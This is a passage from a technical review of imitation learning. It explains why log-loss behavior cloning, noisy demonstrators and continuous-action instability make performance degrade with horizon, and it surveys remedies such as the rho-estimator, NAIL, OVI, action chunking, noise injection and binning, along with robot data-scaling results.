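- **Policy B** gives the commuter's action a probability of 0.998 at every decision on every morning. Its log loss is 24 per morning, and it gives about 24 wrong steering commands on each drive.

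Training by log loss selects B, although A drives perfectly on 999 mornings out of 1,000. If the drive were twice as long and B still gave only about 24 wrong commands in total, a diversion half as frequent would be enough for training to select B. Rohatgi and colleagues show that C is roughly H × log W, where W is the largest factor by which the demonstrator's probability for an action can exceed the policy's (20 in this example). If a policy gives zero probability to even one recorded action, its loss is infinite and training rejects it, however good it is otherwise.

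Statisticians have a method without this weakness, called the ρ-estimator, which Rohatgi and colleagues adapt to imitation learning. It compares policies in pairs. For each recorded run, it takes the ratio x of the probabilities that the two policies give to the whole run and converts it to a bounded score:

τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1)

The score is close to −1 when the first policy fits the run much better than the second and close to +1 when it fits much worse. Against B, policy A scores about −1 on each of 999 ordinary mornings and +1 on the diversion, for a total of about −998, which strongly favors A. The ρ-estimator compares each policy with every rival and picks the one whose worst total is lowest. Its C is constant across horizons, and the estimator needs no interaction.

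The ρ-estimator is hard to compute. The policies a neural network can represent can't be compared one by one, so the developer would have to train one network against another, on a product of H ratios that doesn't split into separate terms for each decision. This makes the ρ-estimator practical only for choosing among a few trained policies. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest training several policies by log loss on separate parts of the recordings, then using the ρ-estimator on the remaining recordings to choose one. This protects against an unlucky sample, such as a small dataset that happens to include the diversion, but C still grows with H.

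### Limits on better algorithms

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each decision must, in the worst case, have a C proportional to H, even with unlimited data. This result has limited practical force because the best policy in the task they construct has a D² of only 2^(−H). At H = 100, multiplying that by 100 still gives a negligible number. They acknowledge this and leave finding a stronger example as an open problem. Their result for ordinary log loss does not have this limitation.

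They analyzed a simple kind of text model to find out whether a better algorithm could improve on these results in reasonable time. The probability of each next token is proportional to exp(θ · φ), where φ is a fixed list of numbers describing the text and the candidate token, and θ is a list of weights to be learned. This resembles a language model in which only the last layer is trained. If such a model can match the demonstrator, log-loss training finds the right weights efficiently.

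If it can't, the problem becomes as hard as one that cryptographers use to build encryption schemes. In "learning parity with noise", the task is to work out which bits of a string are being added together, given examples of whether the sum is odd or even. Some of the examples are wrong. If this is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm for the text model can keep C constant, or even limit its growth to e^((log H)^0.99), which is slower than any power of H.

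The proof does not rule out a C of √H, which would be 100 instead of 10,000 on a task with 10,000 decisions. It also does not apply when the learner has the teacher's probabilities as well as its chosen tokens. For vocabularies of only two tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that splits each run into chunks of K tokens and applies a relaxed ρ-estimator within each chunk. This reduces C to about H/K, but the data and computing time needed rise very steeply with K.

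To detect misspecification, a developer can repeat the larger-model comparison from the previous section and try a model that also receives earlier camera images. The developer can also plot the loss of each test run. If a handful of runs account for most of the total, the model may be less accurate on ordinary runs because it was trained to fit unusual ones. To check, the developer can retrain the model without such runs and compare the loss on ordinary ones.

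None of these checks can detect that the demonstrator relied on information that was never recorded. A model trained only on camera images cannot distinguish a commuter who pulls over for sirens from one who pulls over at random. Someone who knows the task has to identify what the demonstrator could see, hear or remember that the recordings leave out.

### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

The usual sample counts assume that the goal is to match the demonstrator as recorded, mistakes included, so they don't apply when the developer wants the score the demonstrator would have had without the mistakes.

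Sriraman and colleagues describe the demonstrator's errors with a noise rate, η. At each decision, the demonstrator takes the intended action with probability 1 − η and otherwise takes an action drawn from some distribution of errors. The run then continues from the action taken.

Scattered mistakes do little harm in situations that occur often. If the commuter turns the correct way at a junction on 95 mornings out of 100, the most common action is the correct one, so a policy that always takes its most probable action will avoid the error. Mistakes are more of a problem in situations that the demonstrator reaches only after a long stretch without any.

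Sriraman and colleagues construct such a case. A task has H steps, and a wrong action at any step leads to a dead end. Two possible demonstrators intend the same action at every step but the last, where one intends action 1 and the other action 2. The learner has to work out which of them made the recordings. If the demonstrator has a 5 percent chance of slipping at each step and H is 100, only about 6 in 1,000 recorded runs reach the last step, and the rest do not help distinguish the two. The learned policy does not copy the slips, so it reaches the last step every time, and a wrong guess there makes every run fail.

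The number of trajectories needed to match the error-free demonstrator therefore grows roughly as (1 − η)^(−H). The table shows this factor for several noise rates.

| Noise rate | H = 100 | H = 200 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 7.5 | 23,000 |
| 5% | 170 | 28,500 | 2 × 10²² |

Sriraman and colleagues prove that no offline method can avoid this growth in the worst case, even if the learner knows the noise rate and the distribution of errors. The factor stays at about 3 or less while the noise rate times the horizon is at most 1, meaning the demonstrator makes no more than about one mistake per run.

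As with the H² bound in the previous section, the worst case requires mistakes that the demonstrator can't undo. If the commuter jerks the wheel and then steers back to the middle of the lane, the rest of the drive is as informative as before, and the recording also includes a recovery. A developer should estimate both how often mistakes happen and how often they ruin the rest of the run. A second person could review a random sample of recorded decisions. If 6 out of 300 are wrong, the noise rate is about 2 percent, and the factor for 100 decisions is about 7.5 if every mistake is permanent. If most runs return to normal within a few decisions of a mistake, the formula greatly overestimates the factor.

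### Why questions help against noise

In on-policy distillation, the learner produces the run, so a wrong comment from the demonstrator doesn't change where the run goes next. In the example with the dead ends, a learner that has mastered the early steps reaches the last one on every attempt, and the demonstrator names the right action there 97.5 percent of the time. A few dozen attempts are enough to identify that action, whereas a learner working from recordings needs about 160 of them to see the last step even once.

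Sriraman and colleagues prove that if a demonstrator's intended actions are deterministic, the number of rounds need not grow with H, even if the learner doesn't know the noise. This holds when α(1 + ρ) < 1, where α is an upper limit on the noise rate and ρ is the highest probability that the error distribution gives to any single action. The condition ensures that the correct action remains the most common answer. If errors are spread over many actions, α can be close to 1, but if the demonstrator always makes the same mistake, α must be below one half. For demonstrators who vary their actions on purpose, the guarantee requires known noise and a number of rounds proportional to H², which is still far from exponential growth.

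The learner's own runs must also be free of errors. Standard on-policy distillation samples each token from the student's probabilities, so a student that has learned to imitate a noisy teacher repeats the teacher's mistakes in its own runs and reaches the same dead ends. Sriraman and colleagues propose a variant called NAIL (noise-robust aggregation for imitation learning), in which the student always writes its most probable token during training.

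In a test of this, a small transformer had to add 31 numbers between 0 and 6, keeping only the remainder after division by 7 and writing down the running sum at each step. The demonstrator was a network with perfect accuracy. In the noisy condition, each of its tokens had a 20 percent chance of being replaced by a random digit, and after the first wrong sum all later tokens were random. Only about 3 in 1,000 recorded runs were correct throughout.

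Both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. Behavior cloning and two versions of standard distillation learned nothing useful after 3 million runs each. Without noise, behavior cloning learned fastest, as the theory for error-free demonstrations predicts.

The researchers call their rule that one mistake makes everything after it random a worst case. They varied the number of steps from 3 to 31 and the noise from 0 to 20 percent. Behavior cloning got worse as the runs became longer and noisier, but in some intermediate conditions a little noise helped it. They attribute this to the mistakes exposing the learner to a wider range of situations.

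Their other experiment used GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The teacher and student were Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 270 million parameters. Before training, the student solved 9.09 percent of the problems. They added noise by raising the teacher's temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. The teacher solved 59.89 percent of the problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4, where its answers often broke down into random characters.

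With the temperature-4 teacher, behavior cloning and both versions of standard distillation reduced the student's accuracy to zero. One version of NAIL improved on the student's original accuracy. The paper's main text counts the other version among the failures, but the appendix describes it as also passing 9.09 percent. This noise is artificial, because anyone who controls the teacher could lower the temperature, whereas a human demonstrator's mistakes can't be reduced by changing a setting. A high temperature also leaves the teacher's ranking of tokens unchanged, so its probabilities still favor the right token in a sensible context.

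### Supervised fine-tuning compared with on-policy distillation

The temperature-1 results on GSM-8K are more relevant to ordinary practice. All four distillation methods clearly beat supervised fine-tuning, and the best two reached about 40 percent. Sriraman and colleagues think misspecification is the likely reason, since the student has about a quarter of the teacher's parameters. This fits what Zhang, Gai and colleagues found, that fine-tuning falls well short when the student cannot represent the teacher.

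Sriraman and colleagues note that distillation often outperforms fine-tuning in practice even when the teacher and student share an architecture, and they propose noise in the teacher as the explanation. Their experiments only partly support this. Under heavy noise, standard distillation failed just as fine-tuning did, and only NAIL, the variant that always picks the most probable token, succeeded. Noise can therefore explain NAIL's advantage over fine-tuning, but not that of standard distillation.

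The size of the student is the best guide to choosing between fine-tuning and distillation. Fine-tuning should be enough if the student could plausibly match the teacher and the teacher's answers are mostly right. If the student is much smaller than the teacher, distillation is likely to be more accurate, but it takes more computation, which a later section examines.

### Learning the value of actions instead of the actions

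A small learner may fail because it is trained to copy details that don't affect the score. Suppose the commuter picks between two equally fast lanes according to which song is playing. Behavior cloning would need to model how the song determines the lane, but a learner with the information that both lanes are equally good could ignore the song.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea with OVI (on-policy value-based imitation), which requires a model that can represent the demonstrator's values but not necessarily its policy. The value of taking action a in situation s, written Q(s, a), is the average remaining score if the learner takes that action and the demonstrator makes every later decision. In one family of tasks that the paper constructs, the demonstrator reacts to a lot of irrelevant detail in the observations. Any policy class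 that covers all the demonstrators must then be exponentially large, but a two-dimensional value function is enough.

The learner never sees the score, so it can't measure values directly. OVI uses the fact that regret can be written as a sum over decisions:

regret = Σ_h average of [Q(s, demonstrator's action) − Q(s, learner's action)]

The average is over the situations that the learner itself reaches at decision h. OVI handles the decisions in order, from the first to the last:

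1. Run the policy learned so far up to decision h, many times, and ask the demonstrator what to do in each situation reached.
2. Start with a policy that picks among the actions at random.
3. Search the model's possible value functions for the one that rates the demonstrator's answers highest compared with the current policy's choices.
4. Raise the probability of the actions that this value function rates highly.
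5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then average the policies produced along the way and move on to the next decision.

At the end, no value function in the class assigns a much higher value to the demonstrator's choices than to the learner's. The class includes the true value function, so the learner's score must be close to the demonstrator's.

The number of questions needed for the guarantee grows with H⁵, which is 10 billion for 100 decisions, before multiplying by any other factor. A variant reduces this to H³, but the number of rollouts still grows at least as fast as H⁵. Viano and colleagues don't know whether a value-based method can match behavior cloning's much weaker dependence on the horizon.

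They also prove that interaction is necessary. They describe a task with two decisions, three situations and only two candidate value functions, in which offline methods that derive their policy from values lose at least a quarter of a point on average, however much data they have. Two first actions are equally good, but the demonstrator always takes the same one. Because their values are equal, a policy built from values takes the other one half the time and reaches a situation missing from every recording. The learner can't tell from the recordings which action is right there, but could find out by asking the demonstrator once.

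Behavior cloning avoids this problem by copying what the demonstrator does, provided the model can represent that behavior. If it can't, another of their theorems shows that any offline method may need a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of possible situations. Offline learning from values can work if the recordings already cover the situations the learner will reach, but Viano and colleagues do not consider this condition easy to meet.

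In their experiments, the demonstrator was a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning on four standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The learners also had two hidden layers, with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons in each. Offline methods received 10 demonstrations, while interactive methods had 10 rounds of questions about their own runs. The researchers repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds.

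Behavior cloning and DAgger both performed well on all four tasks when the learner's network was at full width, but got worse as it shrank. OVI had the best results across the range of sizes and still performed well with only 2 neurons per layer. SPOIL, an offline method that also learns values, generally deteriorated faster than OVI. DAgger queries the demonstrator and SPOIL learns values, so neither querying nor learning values seems to be enough alone. However, the tasks are small, and the researchers ran a simplified OVI with one policy for all time steps, which the theorem does not cover. They have not tried OVI on language models.

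A policy trained with OVI may also behave quite differently from the demonstrator. In a synthetic task, its score approached the demonstrator's much faster than DAgger's did, but the distance between its runs and the demonstrator's did not shrink. That is fine if the score captures everything that matters, but a developer who chose imitation to keep the demonstrator's habits, including ones that no score measures, would lose them.

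### What to do when interaction is ruled out

The simplest way to handle demonstrator mistakes is to discard the runs that contain them, for example by keeping only the mathematical solutions with a correct final answer. But with a 5 percent chance of error at each decision, only about 1 in 170 runs of 100 decisions has no mistake, and the number of recordings needed still grows exponentially with the length of the run. In the addition task of Sriraman and colleagues, filtering would have left about 9,000 of the 3 million recordings, far fewer than the 160,000 or so error-free examples their demonstrator network had needed to reach perfect accuracy. Filtering by result also removes more of the hard problems than the easy ones, because demonstrators make more mistakes on hard problems.

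Cutting each run at its first mistake keeps more data than discarding the whole run, but still leaves few examples of decisions late in the run. If the demonstrator usually recovers, it is better to keep the whole run and remove only the wrong actions from the training loss, so that the policy learns the recovery but not the mistake. Someone has to identify the wrong actions first, and if a reviewer also supplies the correct ones, this amounts to asking a demonstrator further questions, but only about recorded situations.

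Having the trained policy take its most probable action instead of sampling also reduces scattered errors, and it requires no further training. It does not correct a mistake that the demonstrator makes most of the time, and it removes any variation the demonstrator intended.

A larger network can reduce misspecification, but it may require more demonstrations. If the demonstrator used information that the learner lacks, enlarging the network won't help, and the developer has to record that information or give the model a memory of earlier situations. When the final model must be small, a developer working with text can first train a large model on the recordings, then use it as the teacher for on-policy distillation. This requires no simulator and no further questions to the original demonstrator, but the small model will also learn the large one's errors. Using this method for a car would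 require a simulator to produce the small model's runs.

Splitting a task of 100 decisions into four parts of 25 reduces the noise factor at 5 percent from about 170 to 3.6 for each part. Each part needs new recordings that start from a correct situation, because if the old recordings were cut up, the later pieces would still begin wherever the earlier mistakes had led. In use, a person or a conventional program also has to check that each part has ended properly before the next begins.

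Having the policy predict several actions at once does not change the share of error-free runs, because at 5 percent noise a block of ten actions still contains at least one mistake 40 percent of the time.

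## Collecting and fitting data when actions are continuous

The guarantees so far depend on exact agreement between the learner and the demonstrator. With continuous actions, such as steering angles or the torque on a robot's joint, a policy can come very close to the demonstrator's action but almost never matches it exactly.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a simple example in which the right action depends on one number between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than that number does. With n recorded examples, a learner can predict the action to within about 1/n, but a bound based on counting disagreements gives no useful guarantee, however large n becomes. The outcome depends on how a small error develops after the policy makes it.

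### Stability

A system is stable if the effects of a disturbance fade. To define this precisely, imagine two copies of a system that start from different positions and receive different actions. The system is exponentially stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

gap after t steps ≤ C × [ρ^t × initial gap + Σ_k ρ^(t−k) × difference between the actions at step k]

If ρ is 0.8, a difference between the actions ten steps ago counts for only about a tenth of what it did at first.

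Control engineers call a system open-loop stable if it settles down without anyone reacting to it, like a marble in a bowl. They call it closed-loop stable if it settles down when a policy keeps reacting to it. A broom balanced upright on someone's palm is only closed-loop stable.

A short calculation shows how much depends on stability. Suppose a policy adds a new error of 1 mm at every decision, and the car and policy together multiply the existing deviation by g:

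next deviation = g × deviation + 1 mm

| g | After 10 decisions | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm | 10 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.05 | 13 mm | 209 mm | 2,610 mm |

A car with g = 1.05 that makes ten decisions a second is 2.6 meters off its line after ten seconds. Halving the error made at each decision would delay that drift by only 14 decisions, or 1.4 seconds.

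The factor g depends on both the car and the policy, since a driver who overcorrects can make a stable car weave. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is stable under the learned policy, regret is at most a constant times the policy's error on the demonstrator's runs. A learner that doesn't know the dynamics can't check whether the system is stable under its policy.

### Two systems that produce the same recordings

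Simchowitz and colleagues prove that trouble can arise even if the system is stable both on its own and under the demonstrator's control. Their proof uses a pair of systems that a learner cannot tell apart. In a simplified version, two numbers, p and q, describe the situation, and the policy chooses an action u.

| | Next p | Next q |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1.5p + 0.75q + u | −0.75p |
| System 2 | −0.875p + 0.75q + u | 0 |

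1. Both systems are stable when u is always 0. In system 2, p changes sign and shrinks at every step. In system 1, p would grow by half at every step, except that it drives q down and q then pulls p back. A deviation of 1 rises to about 1.7 and dies away.
2. Every recorded run starts with p = 0. Both demonstrators play u = −0.75q, which keeps p at 0, so the two systems produce identical recordings.
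3. If p were not 0, the demonstrators would act differently. The one in system 1 would add −1.5p to the action and the one in system 2 would add 0.875p. Either correction removes the deviation in one step, but it never appears in the recordings.
4. A smooth policy that copies the recorded actions behaves like u = a × p − 0.75q when p is small. The recordings do not determine a. Because −0.75q cancels the pull from q, the next p is (1.5 + a) × p in system 1 and (a − 0.875) × p in system 2.
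5. For p to shrink, a must lie between −2.5 and −0.5 in system 1, and between −0.125 and 1.875 in system 2. No value of a works in both.

The best compromise, a = −0.3125, multiplies the deviation by about 1.19 at each step in either system. A deviation of 1 mm grows to 31 mm after 20 steps and almost a meter after 40. Doing nothing would have been safe in both systems, but a policy that does nothing fails to copy the demonstrator in ordinary situations. Copying the demonstrator removes the pull that kept system 1 stable.

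Something must first push p away from 0. In the full proof, half the runs start in another region, where the demonstrator's action follows a curve that the recordings determine only approximately. The remaining error, ε, becomes the first deviation. By the theorem, for some such task the policy's error when it acts is at least about 1.05^H × ε, up to a ceiling, even though a learner can reduce its error on the demonstrator's own runs to about ε. The factor 1.05^H is 131 for 100 decisions and about 17,000 for 200. If ε falls in proportion to 1/n, every 14 extra decisions double the number of demonstrations needed.

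The theorem covers every training method that uses only recordings and returns what the researchers call a simple policy. It also covers offline reinforcement learning, where the learner is also given the rewards. A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid the theorem's result by considering only policies that keep the system stable.

This is a worst case, and most tasks will be easier. Still, it weakens the case for using the learning curve described earlier instead of rollouts. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained an ordinary network on their difficult system, its loss on held-out recordings kept falling while its performance in rollouts got worse. Random actions at first caused larger errors than the trained network did, but those errors did not build up.

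### Policies that escape the result

A policy is simple if it depends only on the current situation, its average action changes smoothly with the situation, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every situation. A standard network trained with squared error is simple in this sense. The construction no longer works if the policy lacks any one of these properties.

Suppose that each step multiplies a deviation by the same unknown factor, either 2 or −2. A policy that depends on the time step can correct for 2 on even steps and −2 on odd ones, which cancels the deviation completely within two steps. A policy that doesn't depend on the time step can choose between the two corrections at random. Half the time the deviation vanishes, and otherwise it becomes four times as large. After ten steps only about one run in a thousand still has a deviation, but in that run it is enormous. A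 policy can also choose the correction according to the size of the deviation, which makes the policy very jagged near zero.

The coin-tossing policy is impractical, but popular methods share some of its properties. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into an action. It can give high probability to several quite different actions, and the amount of randomness can vary with the situation. Developers usually choose diffusion policies because demonstrators solve a task in more than one way, but the results of Simchowitz and colleagues suggest these policies may help even when the demonstrator has only one way. On the difficult system, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than the ordinary network, and executing four or eight actions at a time reduced the error further. The protection is only partial, because another of their theorems shows that, for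 a broad class of smooth random policies, error either grows exponentially or falls more slowly with added data than the error on the demonstrator's runs.

### Why unstable systems defeat every method

If only the demonstrator's reactions keep the system stable, the choice of policy no longer matters. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that an error of ε can then grow to 2^H × ε over H decisions, up to a ceiling, whatever the training method and even if the policy remembers the whole run. At that rate, an error of one part in a million reaches full size in about 20 decisions. The proof requires that enough numbers describe the situation, about 43 for 100 decisions, because with only one number a policy could still alternate between guesses.

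A skilled demonstrator makes this worse, because the more steadily someone balances the broom, the less the recordings contain about catching it when it tips. For systems that are unstable on their own, the developer has to change the recordings. The same researchers show that if the recorded situations are spread widely enough around the usual path, ordinary behavior cloning works even on these systems, and its error grows only in proportion to H.

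### Committing to short sequences of actions

In action chunking, the policy observes the situation once, chooses several actions and executes them all before observing again. This doesn't help with a demonstrator's mistakes (see the previous section), but it can stop the learner's own small errors from growing. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove this for open-loop stable systems in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*.

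In the two-systems example, a deviation grows because the policy reacts to it. The policy does not react while a chunk is running, so the system's own stability shrinks the deviation. Suppose one bad reaction can enlarge a deviation fivefold, and the system removes 20 percent of it at each step. After eight steps 17 percent is left, and five times that is still less than the original deviation. If the reaction could enlarge it fiftyfold, 18 steps would be enough. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the enlargement, and once the chunk is long enough, the bound on the total squared error does not depend on H.

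The theorem also assumes that each chunk comes from a policy that is stable in some imagined version of the system, which need not resemble the real one. Zhang and colleagues did not enforce this assumption in their experiments, and chunking still helped. On a version of the difficult system, networks that predicted between 1 and 16 actions at a time all fitted the recordings almost perfectly, but errors grew exponentially for those that predicted the fewest actions at a time.

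Another experiment used a simulated robot arm that has to hang up a tool. The demonstrations came from a deterministic policy that observed the full state, so hidden information and varied strategies can't explain any benefit. With 100 demonstrations, executing a few actions at a time raised the success rate sharply. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first action helped much less. Very long chunks hurt performance, since 32 actions at 20 per second leave the arm moving for about a second and a half without responding to new observations.

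The commands in this task were positions for the robot's hand. A fast built-in controller moved the arm to each position and corrected small disturbances on the way, so the system the policy controlled was open-loop stable. A policy that sets joint torques directly doesn't get these corrections. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without a stabilizing controller, simple chunking performed very badly.

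### Adding noise while the demonstrator acts

Noise injection addresses the unstable case by making recoveries part of the recordings. On the commute, a device would nudge the steering wheel by small random amounts while the commuter drove. The camera would then record the car slightly off its line, along with the commuter's correction. At each decision:

executed action = demonstrator's action + σ × random direction

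recorded action = demonstrator's action

The size of the nudges, σ, is fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues prove that behavior cloning on an equal mix of ordinary and noisy runs has a total squared error of at most about H/σ² times its error on the recordings. The bound requires that the demonstrator can recover from the nudges, so that the system is closed-loop stable, and that both the dynamics and the policies change smoothly. The smoothness condition fails when a robot's foot strikes the ground.

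Noise of equal size in all directions is enough, because the system itself enlarges disturbances in the directions where errors would grow fastest, so the recordings cover those directions best. The developer doesn't have to know what mistakes the learned policy will make and, unlike with DAgger, can collect all the data before training.

The recording must contain the action the demonstrator intended rather than the noisy action that was carried out. In HalfCheetah, each action sets a value between −1 and 1 for each of six joints. When noise changed each value by about 0.4, training on the noisy actions ruined performance, while training on the intended actions improved it. The dataset also needs runs without noise, because constant noise can keep the demonstrator away from the usual path, and the learner then has to guess what to do there.

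Zhang and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, a simulated human figure that has to run without falling. Each run lasted 300 decisions. They trained five policies per setting and measured each over 100 rollouts. In HalfCheetah, large enough noise clearly outperformed plain behavior cloning and matched both DAgger and DART, a method that adjusts the noise over several rounds to resemble the learner's errors. In Humanoid, noise injection gave reliable gains, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute DAgger's worse results to poor rollouts by the half-trained policy and DART's to excessive noise.

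Noise injection needs no simulator, since the learned policy never acts during training. But it can't improve existing recordings, and it puts the demonstrator at risk. The Humanoid demonstrator fell when the noise was too strong, and a fall ended the run. The researchers capped the noise at the level where they still collected 80 percent of the possible decisions. A fall in simulation does no damage, but a real robot could break, and random nudges to a steering wheel in traffic could kill someone. A developer could record the noisy runs on a closed track, provided that recoveries there resemble those on the road.

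### Dividing actions into bins

Many robot models avoid continuous actions by rounding. The developer divides each control's range into equal bins and trains the model to predict a bin, much as a language model predicts a token. This makes log loss usable again, but rounding makes the executed action differ slightly from the demonstrator's.

Cao and Xie work out what this costs. If the demonstrator's choices vary at random and a run earns up to one point per decision, regret is at most about

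H × √(ln|Π| / N) + H² × rounding error

As before, |Π| is the size of the policy class and N is the number of demonstrations. With 256 bins on a range from −1 to 1, the rounding error is at most 0.004. For a run of 100 decisions, the second term is then about 39 points, ignoring constants. Ten times as many bins would reduce it to about 4.

Two conditions make the growth quadratic instead of exponential. The system must be stable, so that the effects of small differences between actions fade. The policy must also be smooth in a stricter sense than in the two-systems argument. It must give nearly the same probabilities to the same bins in two nearly identical situations. If the car drifts by a millimeter, such a policy mostly acts as it would have without the drift, and the stable system removes the drift.

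A demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation can't meet the stricter condition exactly. With equal bins, a weaker version still holds because similar actions fall in the same or nearby bins, and this version is often sufficient. If the demonstrator's actions also change slowly enough with the situation, the loss from rounding is proportional to H and comes to 0.4 points in the example.

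Some developers instead train a network to compress the recorded actions into a small set of codes. These codes can fail in use even when they are very accurate on average over the demonstrator's runs. Cao and Xie construct a stable task in which a policy using such codes loses a fixed share of the score at every decision, even with unlimited recordings, because the rounded actions lead it into situations where that average accuracy no longer applies. Cao and Xie recommend equal bins, especially for copying a consistent demonstrator.

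They also propose a method that does not need a smooth policy. The learner estimates a model of the dynamics from the recordings, uses it to plan the whole run, and then executes the planned actions without observing the states it reaches. The performance loss from rounding is again proportional to H, but an accurate model of a long run is hard to learn. They suggest planning short stretches instead, which would resemble action chunking. With any method, rounding error and error from too few demonstrations add up in the worst case, so collecting more data can't make up for coarse bins.

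### How success grows with data on robots

These bounds do not tell a developer how many hours to record, but several recent experiments measured success at different amounts of data.

In one of the largest studies, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed mobile robot to fold clothes (*Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*). People wearing virtual-reality equipment steered the robot to produce the demonstrations. The model predicts 50 actions at a time by a method closely related to diffusion, and a separate controller running 1,000 times a second carries out the commands. *SuperSuit* (2026) reports a similar curve for a robot that stacks crates, and *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) reports one for a robot hand that inserts a parcel.

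| Task | Amount of data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Folding clothes | 30, 120 and 160 hours | 34%, 84% and 82% |
| Stacking crates | 60, 110, 210 and 410 demonstrations | 20%, 40%, 60% and 75% |
| Inserting a parcel | 50, 100 and 297 demonstrations | 27%, 44% and 100% |

Between 30 and 120 hours, the failure rate for folding fell from 66 to 16 percent, a factor of about four for four times the data. This matches the 1/N rate that theory predicts for a consistent demonstrator with discrete actions, although two data points are too few to establish that relationship. Crate stacking improved more slowly, with failures falling by a factor of about three for seven times the data. Each crate-stacking rate comes from only 20 attempts, so the true value behind the 75 percent could be from about 53 to 89 percent.

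Xu and colleagues conclude that folding success had leveled off by 120 hours because the remaining failures came from situations that only the learned policy reaches. The evidence for this is thin, since success at 160 hours would have been 88 percent instead of 82 if the 1/N trend had continued, and that gap could be partly chance. They then let people take over whenever the robot failed and trained on the corrections, as in DAgger. Success rose from 58 to 74, 82 and 93 percent over three rounds. This shows that corrections can take a policy past the best result from demonstrations alone, though this is no longer offline learning. It doesn't show what corrections would have added to the 84 percent model, because the experiment started from a different model, trained on ten kinds of subtask.

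Recording most demonstrations without the robot can reduce both total recording time and time on the robot. Steering the robot for all 410 demonstrations of crate stacking would take about 31 hours. In *SuperSuit*, recording ten demonstrations that way and 400 without the robot took about 13 hours, including less than one hour on the robot. The policy trained on this mixture succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, compared with 15 for the policy trained only on robot data.

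More demonstrations do not help equally in all conditions. As training data increased, the parcel policies' success rate rose from 27 to 100 percent at normal speed. At double speed, success was not linked to the amount of data, even though every training set covered the full range of recorded speeds. The demonstrator succeeded 84 percent of the time at double speed. For folding, the tests varied the size and color of the clothes and the robot's starting position. Xu and colleagues found that a model with 85 percent success under these variations exceeds 95 percent in familiar conditions. Data is measured in hours on their curve, so it doesn't separate the benefit of new garments and rooms from that of repetition. They recorded another 1,000 hours with handheld grippers in more than 200 homes, covering 5,000 garments, which would allow such a comparison.

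Greater precision can require far more demonstrations. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) measured this effect on three tasks, including inserting a peg and stacking blocks, with demonstrations generated by programs. The failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, as in the learning curves described earlier. But the logarithm of the number needed for a given success rate rose linearly with 1/(P − c), where P is the permitted error and c is a constant for the task. If c is zero and the line passes through the origin, halving the permitted error squares the number of demonstrations needed, for example from 100 to 10,000.

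Pretraining on other tasks can greatly reduce the data a new task needs. The robotics company Generalist trains its models on recordings of people doing ordinary activities while wearing inexpensive sensors. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes 270,000 hours of recordings and a regular decline in prediction error as this dataset grew. In April 2026 the company compared models on several tasks, including folding boxes and packing phones. The GEN-0 design succeeded 19 percent of the time on average without pretraining and 64 percent with it. Its successor GEN-1, pretrained on half a million hours, reached 99 percent with about one hour of robot data per task. GEN-1 also uses reinforcement learning, so its success rate is not due to demonstrations alone.

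By August 2026, the amount of task-specific data had fallen to minutes. According to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the company's newest model averaged 59 percent success on ten short tasks after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. The average rose to 83 percent with five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, and ten small training updates.

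Most of the behavior of a policy made this way comes from pretraining. Models that Generalist had fine-tuned only to put one block in one bowl sometimes sorted blocks by color, and one removed a sheet of paper that covered the bowl. Such improvisation was more common in models that had received fewer training updates on the new task. It can help a robot recover when it departs from the recorded demonstrations, but it also means that a developer who reviews all 50 demonstrations has seen only a small part of what shaped the robot's behavior.

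## Choosing a training method for fixed data

Many offline methods are meant to learn a better policy than behavior cloning does from the same recordings. Most of them keep the log loss and add a penalty or a second network, and part of their reported advantage disappears once the cloning baseline has proper safeguards against overfitting. Extra data can help more than an extra penalty, because auxiliary recordings can show what happens after actions the demonstrator seldom took, and recorded rewards show which results were good. The choice of method therefore depends mainly on what the recordings contain.

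### Behavior cloning with regularization

A large network trained on a few demonstrations can memorize them, accidental details included, and then act badly in situations that differ only slightly. Regularization discourages this. Its simplest form, weight decay, adds a penalty on the size of the network's parameters:

minimize over θ: Σ −log π_θ(a | s) + λ × Σ θ²

The first sum runs over the recorded pairs and the second over the parameters. A larger λ gives a smoother policy that fits individual pairs less exactly. Developers can also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, or stop training early, as Ho and Ermon did.

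Li and colleagues needed regularization to nearly match the demonstrator on the walking tasks, and a small amount of weight decay was enough. Without it, their cloned policies did well early in training and then got worse, which is typical of overfitting. A network that learned both an action and how much to vary it also did much worse than one that returned a single action.

### ValueDICE and its reduction to behavior cloning

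Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues introduced ValueDICE in 2020. Like GAIL, it tries to match how often the demonstrator visits each situation and takes each action there. A car that spends time near the verge would count as a poor match for the commuter, even if no recorded action conflicts with its steering. A second network, the critic, gives each pair of situation and action a score ν. Training alternates between updating the critic to lower the following quantity and updating the policy to raise it.

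log mean[exp(ν(s, a) − γ × ν(s′, π))] − (1 − γ) × mean[ν(s, π)]

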